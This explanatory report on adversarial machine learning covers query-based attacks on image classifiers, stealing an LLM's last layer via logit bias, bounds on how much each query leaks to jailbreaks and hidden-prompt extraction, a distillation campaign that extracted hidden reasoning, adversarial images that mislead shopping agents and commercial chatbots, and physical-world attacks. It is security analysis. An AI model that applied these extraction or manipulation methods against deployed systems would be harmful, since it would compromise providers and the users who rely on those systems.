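An API may also let callers shape the output with a setting called logit bias. A language model computes a score zᵢ, called a logit, for every token i in its vocabulary, and converts the scores to probabilities with pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σ exp(zⱼ). Logit bias lets the caller add a number to any zᵢ before the conversion. Customers use it to ban a word or to restrict answers to "yes" and "no". But if the API lists only the five most likely tokens, a caller can choose which tokens appear on the list by raising their scores.

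### Scores and labels on an image classifier

Suppose an attacker wants a classifier to mistake a picture of a cat for a dog. The picture is 32 by 32 pixels in colour, or 3,072 numbers. If the API returns the score for "dog", the attacker can estimate the gradient one number at a time with 6,144 queries, two for each number.

With random directions u₁ to uₙ, the cheaper estimate is

g ≈ (1/2hn) Σ [f(x + h·uᵢ) − f(x − h·uᵢ)] uᵢ,

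where f is the score and h the size of the nudge. With 50 directions, this costs 100 queries. The estimate is poor, because its cosine with the true gradient averages only about 0.13. A step along it therefore raises the score about an eighth as much as an equally long step along the true gradient, but for a sixty-first of the queries. The attacker takes many rough steps and corrects course along the way.

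If the API returns only the label, this method fails, since a small nudge almost never changes the label and nearly every difference is zero. The attacker instead starts from a picture that the model already labels "dog" and blends the cat into it until the label is about to switch. Each query halves the interval containing the switching point, so ten queries locate it to about one part in a thousand. At that point, a tiny nudge can either keep the label "dog" or change it. The attacker tries, say, 100 random nudges, adds up those that keep the label and subtracts those that don't. The sum points roughly away from the boundary, into the region the model labels "dog". The attacker steps in that direction, then blends towards the cat again, usually reaching the boundary closer to the cat than before.

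Each such round takes about 110 queries, and an attack needs many rounds. Published label-only attacks typically take thousands of queries or more per picture, whereas the better score-based attacks can take hundreds. Withholding scores slows the attack but doesn't prevent it. It can also make a model seem more robust than it is. For example, a defence that pushes every confidence to 100% makes score-based attacks fail but leaves the boundary where it was, so a label-only attack still works.

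### How log-probabilities revealed a model's width

Detailed output can also expose part of the model itself. In March 2024, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* that ordinary API access was enough to extract the last layer of some OpenAI models.

The last layer multiplies a list h of d numbers, the model's internal summary of the text so far, by a table of weights W:

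z = W·h.

The model's final weight matrix, W, has one row for each token in the vocabulary and d columns, where d is the width of the layer. For a model with 50,000 tokens and a width of 1,024, each reply contains a list of 50,000 logits that is a weighted sum of the same 1,024 columns. If an attacker collects the lists for 2,000 prompts, only 1,024 of them are linearly independent, and the attacker can calculate the rest from those. Counting the independent lists gives d. The same calculation recovers W, except for an unknown change of coordinates.

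OpenAI's API returned log-probabilities for only a few top tokens, but callers could get information about the others by using logit bias to bring one group of tokens after another onto the list. For under $20, the researchers extracted the last layer of two small models, ada and babbage, and confirmed that their widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo and estimated that extracting its whole last layer would cost under $2,000.

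OpenAI and Google changed their APIs in response. OpenAI stopped logit bias from affecting the log-probabilities it reports, so customers kept both features but could no longer combine them in this way. The attack had worked because the two features, which looked harmless, gave callers more information together than either did alone. It recovered only the last layer, which is not enough to run a model.

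### How many bits a reply leaks

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, looked for one rule that would cover all these outputs. They write T for what the attacker wants to find out and Z for everything visible in a reply. The leak per query is the mutual information between them,

I(Z;T) = E[log₂ p(z,t) / (p(z)·p(t))],

which is zero if replies have nothing to do with T and one bit if a reply settles an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. They claim that an attacker who accepts a failure probability of ε needs at least

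N ≥ log₂(1/ε) / I(Z;T)

queries, and that a good strategy needs only about that many. They define the leak in the lower bound as the most that any single query can reveal.

The lower bound fails when T is the result of a fair coin toss and the model reports it correctly every time. Each reply leaks one bit, so one query is enough to learn T, but for ε = 1% the formula gives log₂(100) ≈ 6.6, or at least seven queries.

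The error is in the last steps of the proof, which rely on Fano's inequality, a standard result that compares the uncertainty at the start with the uncertainty left at the end. For a yes-or-no question, it gives N·I ≥ H(T) − h(ε), where H(T) is the initial uncertainty in bits and h(ε) is the uncertainty that a failure rate of ε allows. For the coin, the right-hand side is 1 − 0.08, so N ≥ 0.92/I, which one query satisfies. The proof replaces the right-hand side with log₂(1/ε), which doesn't follow.

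The formula's estimate is also too high when replies are unreliable, although the scaling is about right. Suppose each reply reports the coin correctly 60% of the time, independently of the others. Each reply then leaks about 0.029 bits, so the formula gives a minimum of 229 queries. But an attacker who keeps asking until one answer leads by 12 will be right more than 99% of the time, after about 59 queries on average. If the replies are right only 55% of the time, the leak falls to a quarter and the average rises to about 225 queries. Halving the leak therefore roughly doubles the number of queries needed, at least when each reply leaks little.

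For a long secret, such as the hidden instructions a developer gives a chatbot, Kaneko and Baldwin derive a different bound. If the secret is one of K equally likely strings,

N ≥ ((1 − ε)·log₂K − 1) / I(Z;T).

This bound follows from Fano's inequality. For a 200-bit secret and a permitted error of ε = 1%, it is 197/I. Tightening ε to 0.1% raises it only to about 199/I, so the length of the secret matters far more than the permitted error.

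The theory doesn't fit jailbreaks well. Anyone who reads a reply can see whether the attack worked, so the attacker isn't trying to discover a fixed fact. The hard part is finding a prompt that works, and the proof doesn't cover that search, so for jailbreaks the rule has to rest on experiments.

Kaneko and Baldwin tested jailbreaks, extraction of hidden instructions, and recovery of text that a model had been made to forget on seven models, including GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 4. Attackers needed about a thousand queries when they saw only answers, about a hundred when they also saw logits, and a few dozen when they saw the full reasoning. Adding either logits or reasoning increased the information leaked by roughly half a bit per query. By the inverse rule, that increase cuts the number of queries tenfold only if answers alone leak about 0.06 bits per query.

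If the number of queries is inversely proportional to the leak, plotting one against the other on logarithmic scales gives a slope of −1. Attacks that adapted to earlier replies had slopes between −0.97 and −1.03. Attacks that only paraphrased a fixed request had slopes between −0.32 and 0.26, so extra output helped them little or not at all. Richer replies therefore mainly help attackers who can use one reply to choose the next query.

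The slope of the line is better evidence than its height, because Kaneko and Baldwin estimated the leak with a trained network that approximates it from below, and an estimate that is too low makes the predicted minimum too high. They also stopped each attack at 2,000 queries. For most of the models, the "reasoning" was text that the model wrote when asked to think step by step, which may differ from the hidden reasoning of a newer model. The figures of a thousand, a hundred and a few dozen describe these models and attacks, so a provider can't use them as safety limits.

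Kaneko and Baldwin found that lowering the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words less random, made replies leak less and attacks take longer. A provider that lets callers set the temperature therefore gives them some influence over how much leaks.

### Hidden reasoning as a target

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer show customers the full reasoning of their models, and often return a summary of it with the answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, calls reasoning a prime target for companies that want to copy a model.

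OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published on 30 September 2026, describes an attempt, begun in early July, to extract this protected reasoning. The operators got the model to reproduce its reasoning visibly, without breaking OpenAI's encryption or reaching stored conversations. According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* (2026), OpenAI saw 16,000 suspicious prompts from 4,000 users on 24 and 25 July. That is an average of four prompts per user over two days, too few for an ordinary rate limit to catch. There were 15,000 suspicious users by 28 July, when OpenAI says it stopped the operation.

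OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot, but CyberScoop notes that OpenAI published no technical evidence for this. In *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026) recovered hidden reasoning from Anthropic's and Google's models as well as OpenAI's.

On 20 November, OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* described defences that combine model training, filters and action against groups of accounts. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表 攻撃の成功率は社内試験で54％から0.2％に* (2026), gives results from internal tests. Attempts to extract the model's reasoning about earlier questions succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its launch defences, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra. For reasoning about the current question, the rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. The attackers were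 six AI models that adapted to the replies and saw only what an outside user would see.

If those rates applied to all 16,000 prompts sent in July, successes would fall from 8,640 to 32. But the model and its defences changed together, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed. It also can't cover attacks that nobody has thought of yet, and OpenAI called the method used in the July campaign novel.

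### What the reasoning is worth

Hiding reasoning makes sense only if a copy trained without it performs worse. OpenAI tested this by training two students from the same starting model on coding and defensive security tasks, one on the teacher's full reasoning and the other on the summaries that customers see. Both then received light reinforcement learning. ExploitBench, one of the two tests, measures how far a model can exploit known software flaws.

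| Test | Stage and reasoning allowance | Trained on summaries | Trained on full reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench | Before reinforcement learning, largest | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench | After, largest | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| ExploitBench | After, about 16,000 tokens | 18.0% | 13.6% |
| SEC-bench Pro | Before, largest | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro | After, largest | 30.6% | 38.4% |

Full reasoning helped when the students could reason at length, but summaries worked better when the students' reasoning allowance was small. Anthropic reports a similar gap in its own test, where a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and one trained on summaries scored 71.8%.

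A student that scores 71.8% without seeing the full reasoning is still useful to a competitor. Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* that researchers usually test a defence right after distillation, although a real attacker would keep training the student. In their experiments, training on data easily obtained from current APIs, followed by reinforcement learning, improved a student's reasoning as much as the full hidden reasoning did. They conclude that a defence probably fails if its outputs let an attacker reconstruct even approximate reasoning.

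OpenAI's results only partly fit this. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between the students on SEC-bench Pro from 11.8 to 7.8 points but widened it on ExploitBench from 6.4 to 9.8. OpenAI used only a little reinforcement learning, and a competitor with a large computing budget could do much more. Hiding reasoning is therefore most likely to remain useful against attackers who can't afford that further training.

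Distillers can also ask the model to write a substitute for its reasoning. In its February report, Anthropic said that DeepSeek had Claude write out, step by step, the reasoning that might lie behind finished answers. This text isn't Claude's actual reasoning, but it may be close enough to train on.

### What honest users lose

Protecting a model's reasoning affects many more customers than the few affected by separating logit bias from log-probabilities. Software that runs long tasks often replaces old messages with a summary to shorten the conversation, or changes the model's tools partway through. According to 日本時事新聞, such changes make the API for OpenAI's newest models discard the reasoning that came after the edited point. The model then has to redo that reasoning, which costs more, takes longer and can produce a worse answer.

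Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* describes similar drawbacks. Its API returns an error if the earlier conversation has changed, unless the developer lets it drop the affected reasoning, which can significantly increase token use. Anthropic offers tools for shortening conversations, and says that leaving the history unchanged also makes requests cheaper and faster because the API can reuse stored work.

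Some of the restrictions also protect customers. Hidden reasoning can contain private information, and a developer who publishes a log can't check the encrypted part for it. On several of Anthropic's newest models, only the account that created the reasoning, or a linked account, can use it, so a leaked log exposes less.

When a provider hides reasoning text, the loss hardest to make up for is oversight. O'Shei (2026), in *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation*, objects that customers pay for reasoning tokens and need them to trace what an autonomous system did. He writes that reasoning text isn't always reliable, but it is often the first sign that an agent has gone wrong, and seeing it can let someone stop the agent before it does damage. Customers can still watch the agent's actions and read the summary, but they can't check what the summary left out. They have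 to rely on the provider, which can read the full text, to notice problems.

It is also unclear how often OpenAI's filters block innocent requests, because 日本時事新聞 found no such figure in its November account. Without that figure, the 0.2% is hard to judge, since a model that refused every question about its reasoning would score even lower. Anthropic's trade-off is easier to assess because it published a limit of 0.1% for wrongly blocked requests.

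API providers cannot hide some of the output that is valuable to attackers. Anthropic reported that DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against a scoring guide, to guide the training of another model. A grade is already about as short as a reply can be, and an honest customer who asks for one needs to see it. OpenAI's revised usage policy, in force since 20 November, therefore forbids customers from using its models to grade, rank or select data to build a competing model.

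## Is the size of a perturbation a good measure of control over inputs?

Researchers usually set a perturbation budget for adversarial examples, which limits how much an attacker can change an input. For pictures, the size of a change is easy to compute, but limiting it rules out some changes that nobody would notice and allows others that make a picture show something else.

### Three ways to measure a change

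Write δ = x′ − x for the change to a picture, with every colour value scaled to run from 0 to 1. The constraint is

‖δ‖ₚ ≤ ε, where ‖δ‖ₚ = (Σ|δᵢ|ᵖ)^(1/p).

The choice of p in the Lp norm determines which changes the attacker may make to an input. The survey *Adversarial Machine Learning in Image Classification* (Machado, Silva and Goldschmidt, 2020) lists L0, L1, L2 and L∞ as the usual choices. L0 and L∞ can be defined more simply than by the general formula.

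| Norm | What it measures | What a small budget allows |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | The number of pixels changed | Any change at all to a few pixels |
| L2 | The square root of the sum of squared changes | A faint change everywhere or a strong change in a few places |
| L∞ | The largest change to any single value | A faint change to every value at once |

The usual L∞ budget for small pictures is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so the attacker may change every value by up to eight steps. If all 150,528 values in a 224 by 224 colour picture change by the full eight steps, the L2 size of the change is (8/255) × √150,528, or about 12.2. An L2 budget of that size would permit this faint change, but it would also let the attacker turn 49 black pixels white.

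A person would not notice if the same picture were shifted one pixel to the right. But if the picture has a sharp edge between black and white running from top to bottom, the shift changes 224 pixels from black to white or from white to black. That change has an L∞ size of 1, about 32 times the budget, and an L2 size of about 26, more than twice the 12.2.

### What a norm makes possible

Researchers adopted the constraint partly because it makes the correct label known. If a picture shows a horse, every picture within a small enough ε of it should also show a horse, so a tester can generate millions of test cases without anyone having to label them. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) reports that the researchers who introduced the measure meant it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped its solution would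 carry over to other problems.

A norm also gives an attack algorithm a boundary to search within. Projected gradient descent (PGD) starts from a random change inside the budget and repeats one update:

δ ← clip(δ + α·sign(∇L), −ε, ε).

∇L measures how the model's loss changes with each input value. At each step, the attack moves every value by α in the direction that raises the loss, then reduces any total change larger than ε to ε. With α = 2/255 and ε = 8/255, a value that starts unchanged and always moves the same way reaches the limit after four steps.

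Adversarial training, the most common defence, runs this attack during training and teaches the model the correct label for each altered picture. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that a training step with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

Randomised smoothing uses a norm to prove a guarantee. The defender adds random noise with standard deviation σ to many copies of the input, classifies each copy and returns the most common answer. If that answer has a probability p above one half under the noise, no change with an L2 size below

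R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter it, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, R is about 1.16. The defender can only estimate p by sampling, and even 100,000 noisy copies that all get the same answer prove a radius of only about 3.8σ at 99.9% confidence. Covering the whole 8/255 budget on a 224 by 224 picture needs a radius of 12.2, and so noise with a standard deviation over three times the full range from black to white. No picture would survive that.

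### The best scores so far

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly after an attack changes them by at most ε. The RobustBench leaderboard measures it with AutoAttack, a combination of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) lists the top entry in each category, all from *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024).

| Test pictures | Budget | Accuracy on unaltered pictures | Robust accuracy |
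|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (32 by 32 pixels, 10 classes) | L∞, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% |
| CIFAR-10 | L2, 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |
| CIFAR-100 (32 by 32 pixels, 100 classes) | L∞, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% |
| ImageNet (larger photographs, 1,000 classes) | L∞, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |

The L2 result looks better mostly because the budget is smaller. Changing every value in a CIFAR-10 image by 8/255 gives an L2 change of about 1.7, more than three times the L2 budget of 0.5.

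Amini and colleagues took adversarially trained models and, without changing their weights, replaced any internal value close to its usual average with that average. This removes small variations that an attacker could exploit, and it beat the previous CIFAR-10 robustness record of 73.71%.

Progress has been slow since. Bunzel found in July 2026 that the newest model on the leaderboard dated from 2024. *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs* (Stalder, Grewe and colleagues, 2026) reports a defence that adds random noise to the picture and then smooths it. The defence ranks second on AutoAttack with about 35% of the usual training computation. In one small network, it raised robust accuracy from 58.28% to 67.24%, but only to 62.36% when the attack averaged over the noise.

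A reported robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true value, because a better attack may break more pictures. Gilmer and colleagues count 18 published defences that later work found weaker than first reported. Two strong attacks can also miss different failures. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compared a new attack with an established one on CIFAR-10, under L0 budgets of 5 to 20 pixels. The new attack broke 455 pictures that the established one missed, and missed 263 that the established one broke.

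Large models trained on images and captions do much worse. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) reports an average robust accuracy of 38.39% for adversarially trained CLIP at a budget of only 1/255.

### Few attackers have to stay close

Gilmer and colleagues found that more than fifty defence papers gave the attacker a random picture from the test data and allowed changes of size up to ε. They then looked for a real system where an attacker would face that restriction, and sorted attackers by what they have to achieve.

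| What the attacker must do | Example |
|---|---|
| Make a change that nobody can detect | They found no compelling example |
| Keep the content of a given input | Streaming a pay-per-view boxing match past a copyright detector |
| Supply something that looks ordinary | Getting past guards and a face-recognition camera in disguise |
| Supply anything that carries a payload | Spam, or malware that still runs |
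| Supply anything at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that recognises its owner's face |

Boxing fans watching a pirated stream know it is pirated and will put up with odd cropping, so the pirate has no reason to be subtle. A spammer who sends pictures can compose them from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to.

A defence built for one norm can fail completely against an attacker who doesn't keep to that norm. Gilmer and colleagues tested the best defence for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The defence withstood L∞ changes of up to 0.3, but when the attacker changed only the background, leaving the digit readable, the defended model misclassified every image. Drawing a straight line across the digit at a random angle also caused errors, with a median of six queries and no knowledge of the model.

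They also describe an attack in which the attacker submits unaltered pictures until the model gets one wrong. Adversarial training usually makes this easier because it lowers accuracy on such pictures. By Bunzel's figures, the most robust CIFAR-10 model misclassifies 6.4% of unaltered pictures and the best undefended model 0.5%, so an attacker would need about 16 pictures on average to find a mistake in the first and about 200 in the second.

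Ian Goodfellow, one of Gilmer's co-authors, gave the number of mistakes less weight. An attacker cares more about whether a mistake is easy to find and repeat, and he suggested choosing a model according to how often attackers will appear. Suppose a share q of inputs comes from attackers who stay within ε, and the undefended model gets all of those wrong. The robust model is more accurate overall when

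q > (a − b) / (a − b + r),

where a and b are the accuracies of the undefended and robust models on ordinary pictures and r is the robust accuracy. For CIFAR-10, with a = 99.5%, b = 93.6% and r = 75.28%, the threshold is about 7%. For ImageNet, where the best undefended model scores 91.0%, it is about 16%. The true thresholds are probably lower, because the best undefended models also have different designs. When Bunzel compared 96 of the robust CIFAR-10 models with undefended models of the same or a similar design, the average accuracy gap was 7.6 points instead of 12.

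Hostile pictures will rarely make up as many as one in 14 of those sent to a photo-sorting service. The share might be that high for a filter for banned images, but the people who upload those images only need to keep them recognisable, so their changes don't have to be small.

### Distance and what people see

Experiments can test whether a perturbation's norm reflects what people notice. *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) found that 27 of the 32 papers it surveyed used pixel norms. Half of the 27 did so because other papers had, and a fifth assumed without evidence that norms match human perception. Based on its own tests of the small changes that a human inspector would typically face, it cautions against pixel norms and several alternatives, including structural similarity, a common measure of image quality.

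*Perceptual Evaluation of Adversarial Attacks for CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) also asked people to judge adversarial pictures and rejected the norms, but it concluded that image-quality measures were a solid substitute. The two studies disagree about what should replace the norms.

A small norm limit can also let an attacker change what a picture shows. Bartoldson and colleagues took the 2,629 CIFAR-10 pictures on which AutoAttack had beaten their best model and showed them to three people and GPT-4. They judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the original label no longer fitted. In 39% of those, most of the people made the same mistake as the model, because the attack had made the picture look convincingly like something else.

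If the three people had classified all the remaining test pictures correctly, their average score would have been about 90%. Removing the invalid pictures raises the model's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. The three people were on the research team, so the exact figures are tentative. A separate forecast, based on training runs of many sizes, also levelled off near 90%.

No choice of ε fixes both problems. An ε large enough to allow a one-pixel shift would admit many more invalid pictures, and one small enough to exclude invalid pictures would rule out even more changes that people can't see.

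### The case for keeping the test

The simplest defence of the norm is that many attackers can make small changes as well as large ones. Someone who can upload any image file can upload one that differs from a photograph by 8/255, so a model that fails against that change also fails against that person. Robustness to small changes is therefore necessary for security against such attackers, but not sufficient. The argument applies only where the attacker can make such changes. Changing every byte of a program by 3% would break it, and someone who has to print a picture and hold it up to a camera has only rough control over the pixels.

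The other defence, which Goodfellow made, is that work on small changes can be useful basic research if it exposes something fundamental about neural networks. For example, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, sampled pictures that a standard CIFAR-10 network confidently put in one class, many of them meaningless noise to a person. Those pictures varied along about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, compared with roughly 20 for natural pictures of one kind of object. If the "cat" region extends along almost every dimension, every photograph of a dog lies close to some point the network calls a cat.

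Across 18 networks, they found that those with smaller regions had higher robust accuracy. They regard small-norm robustness as a warm-up problem for alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as people intend, because both require good behaviour over a vast space of inputs. But the hope that solving the small-norm problem would solve others has not been fulfilled so far. Gilmer and colleagues note that the best defences were trained directly against one norm and tend to fail under others.

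### Small changes and commercial models

AI agents that shop or browse for people may give an attacker a better reason to be subtle. A seller could upload a product photograph that looks normal to shoppers but misleads an agent. *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* (2026) studied this kind of attack on agents that have to respect a price limit. The altered photograph has to look ordinary, but shoppers never see the original, so even here the attacker doesn't have to stay within a set distance of it.

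The study used public models as surrogates to compute the altered pictures, then tried the pictures on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The attack succeeded 13% or 16% of the time with one surrogate, 41% with two and 45% with four. So neither ε nor a query budget reflects which surrogates an attacker has.

Other attacks have transferred to several companies' models at once. *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline* (2025) reported success rates above 90% against GPT-4.5, GPT-4o and o1. In one of its tests, the rates were 85% against GPT-4o, 76% against Gemini 2.0 and 17% against Claude 3.5. The rate also depends on how success is measured. Under the strictest keyword test in the same comparison, it was only 14% against GPT-4o.

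*Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows newer models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, describing a panda as a dog and a pizza as elephants when tested through their ordinary websites. In a test on 50 pictures, the attack still succeeded at least 90% of the time against GPT-4o and GPT-5 after JPEG compression or resizing. *One Attack to Fool Them All* (2026) also got altered images past automatic moderation, but warns that its success rates don't show that every model or application is equally vulnerable.

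### Limits that fit the attacker better

One alternative to limiting the size of a perturbation is to change the picture in a way that people accept. *Demiguise Attack* (2021) describes attacks that shift the hues and saturations of a whole picture, or recolour objects within a natural range. It argues that the results often look unrealistic, and instead limits the change by perceptual similarity, which compares a neural network's representations of the pictures. This measure ignores many harmless pixel differences, but it depends on a neural network, and adversarial examples can fool neural networks.

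Another replacement is to test several norms. *Auto-ART* (2026) attacked ten RobustBench models under L1, L2 and L∞, with several budgets for each. This reveals defences that work only against the norm they were trained on. However, the worst result depends on the largest budget tested, and *Auto-ART*'s L∞ budgets went up to 0.3, almost ten times the benchmark's. A budget that large lets an attacker remove much of a picture's contrast.

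For programs and network traffic, it makes more sense to state the limits on the object itself. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (2019) requires that the attacker be able to carry out the changes and that malware still work afterwards. The result must also look plausible and survive any cleaning the defender applies. Someone disguising network traffic can pad or delay a packet, but can't make it arrive before they send it.

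Under these limits, the attacker can't search by setting the model's features one at a time. Suppose a malware detector looks at which functions a program calls, and the attacker wants to add one call that is typical of harmless apps. Copying the call from a real app also copies the code around it, which adds other calls. The study calls these side-effect features, and they can help or hurt the attack. The number of tweets in Suciu and colleagues' experiment was also a side-effect feature.

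Counting changes can still be useful when the count reflects how much the changes hurt the attacker. Lowd and Meek's count of added words suited spam, because the spammer has a fixed message to deliver and more padding makes it harder to read. Gilmer and colleagues likewise exempt some earlier spam research from their criticism because it gave a realistic reason for limiting the number of changes.

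### Why text has no ε

Text has no equivalent of the 8/255 limit on changes to each pixel in an image, because a word can't be changed by an arbitrarily small amount. A projected gradient descent (PGD) step on a language model's input embeddings produces a vector that doesn't match any token. An attacker who can only enter text has to substitute a real token, which may have a different meaning.

Changed words are easy to count, but their number is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. Deleting "not" from "do not send the payment" reverses the instruction, while a paraphrase can change every word and keep the meaning. A cap on length doesn't restrict the attacker much either. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ ways to add 20 tokens to a prompt. A tester could instead measure distance in a language model's internal representation, but that has the same weakness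 as perceptual similarity for images.

The constraint also requires an original x to measure from. A person who types a request to a chatbot writes all of it, so there is no original to compare it with. When an attacker adds text to material somebody else wrote, there is an original, but the added text can work without resembling anything around it. That attacker's limits are how much of the context window they can write, and where.

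## What changes when the attacker must act through the physical world?

An attacker with digital access sets the exact values that the model receives. When Nasr and colleagues altered 13 bytes of an email attachment, Gmail's network received those same 13 bytes. An attacker acting through the physical world changes an object, a face or a sound, which a camera, microphone or other sensor then converts into the model's input.

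Changes that fool a network in a digital image can be lost when the attacker has to print them. In *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues fooled a face-recognition network in every trial by editing photographs directly. The edits changed each pixel of the face by 1.7 on average, on a scale from 0 to 255. Printing such a change and scanning it back in produced an average error of 22.9 per pixel, about 13 times the size of the change.

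*Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) lists several such difficulties for road signs. These difficulties make up the first three rows below. The other two rows cover what an attacker can learn by trying.

| | Digital access | Physical access |
|---|---|---|
| Values | Exact | Printers and sensors distort colours, and very faint changes disappear |
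| Area | The whole picture | The object alone, because the background varies |
| View | Fixed | Angle, distance and light vary |
| Attempts | Up to the query budget | Often few, sometimes in front of witnesses |
| Feedback | A reply to each query | Often only what an onlooker can see, such as whether a car stops |

### Optimising over many views

An attacker can allow for varying views by designing a pattern for all of them at once. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, call their method for this expectation over transformation. It looks for the altered object x′ that maximises

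E[log P(y | t(x′))] − λ·E[d(t(x′), t(x))].

Here x is the original object, y is the wrong label the attacker wants, and t is a randomly chosen view, which may rotate the object, dim it or add camera noise. E is the average over all views. The first term rewards a pattern that produces the wrong label in most views. The second penalises the visible difference d, and λ sets its weight. In practice, the attacker simulates a fresh batch of views at each step and adjusts the pattern to work better on average across them.

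Suppose a toy classifier looks at four neighbouring pixels, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white), and gives the wrong label when

3x₁ − x₂ + 3x₃ − x₄

is above 3. The original object is black, so it scores 0. A striped pattern of white, black, white, black scores 6 and fools the classifier. If the camera moves by one pixel, the stripes swap places and the score drops to −2. The average over the two views is 2, below the threshold. A plain white patch scores only 4, but it scores 4 in both views, so expectation over transformation prefers it. The patch changes four pixels where the stripes change two. Athalye and colleagues found the same trade-off, in that a wider range of views generally requires a larger perturbation.

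"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" tests its attack on a standard image classifier whose weights the attacker has. The classifier gave altered flat pictures the attacker's chosen wrong label in 96.4% of simulated views on average, and simulated three-dimensional objects in 83.4%. In 100 photographs of each of two 3D-printed objects, it called a turtle a rifle 82% of the time and a baseball an espresso 59% of the time.

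### Glasses and stickers

The two best-known physical attacks from this period used cheap printed patterns. Sharif and colleagues printed patterned eyeglass frames for about $0.22 a pair. They computed each pattern from a set of photographs of the wearer, and penalised abrupt colour changes and colours the printer couldn't reproduce. Three of the researchers wore the frames in a windowless room, at a fixed distance from the camera, with neutral expressions and small changes of pose. The researchers knew the networks' weights. The networks failed to recognise the wearers in 80% to 100% of photographs. Attempts to impersonate a particular person succeeded in 16% to 100%.

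These rates depended on details of the system. One wearer could not evade recognition by one of the networks until he wore larger frames, possibly because he was the only researcher in its training data who wore glasses. When the system required a minimum confidence before naming anybody, one impersonation's success rate fell from 88% to 48%, and the two that had succeeded 16% of the time stopped working.

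Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign, in shapes that could pass for graffiti or street art. The stickers were plainly visible, so a norm bound would have ruled them out. In photographs taken from 15 positions, 1.5 to 12 metres away and at angles of up to 60 degrees, the network classified the sign with the art-like stickers as a 45 mph speed limit every time. In video from a car moving at up to 20 mph, it did so in 84.8% of the sampled frames. Again, the researchers knew the network's weights. They also cropped the sign out of each image by hand, and the rate fell to about 70% with a partly random crop.

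A driving system has to find a sign in the scene before it can classify it. *Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) notes that another group reported that Eykholt and colleagues' stickers did not fool the best sign detectors of the time. Eykholt's group then extended its method to one detector.

The sticker attack still works on some research classifiers. In *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), two printed bars covered about 19% of a speed limit sign, and four ordinary classifiers were correct in only 6 of 16 photographs taken from up to 4.6 metres away. A hardened training method raised this to 12 of 16.

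### Research models and cars on sale

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported consistent success against one commercial system in real driving. For *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), Wang, Xie and colleagues borrowed or rented four recent car models from best-selling US brands. They reproduced three published attacks meant to hide a sign, including Eykholt and colleagues' method, and computed each pattern on two public surrogate models. Two of the cars recognised stop signs and three recognised speed limits, which gave 30 combinations of attack, surrogate, car and sign type. They tested each combination three times, at 5 mph on a sunny rooftop car park.

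Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked, and the other two worked every time, both on the stop sign and the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original papers transferred the attacks between research models. The overall rate understates how vulnerable that one car was. One version of Eykholt and colleagues' method worked on it in all three runs, although the method had transferred between research models only 18.9% of the time. Three runs at walking pace are too few to give a precise rate for any combination.

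This is partly because some cars remember signs. When Wang and colleagues showed a sign for one second, hid it for a minute and then drove on, three of the four models still acted as if the sign were there until they had passed the spot. An attacker who wants to hide a sign from such a car must succeed at every moment when the car could detect it. If a sticker hides the sign in 90% of looks, and the car takes ten independent looks as it approaches, the sign stays hidden throughout only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%, of the time. Memory helps an attacker who wants a false sign to appear, since one detection is enough. A fake sign that fools only 10% of looks succeeds at least once in ten looks 65% of the time. Consecutive looks are not independent, so the effect of memory is probably smaller than these figures suggest.

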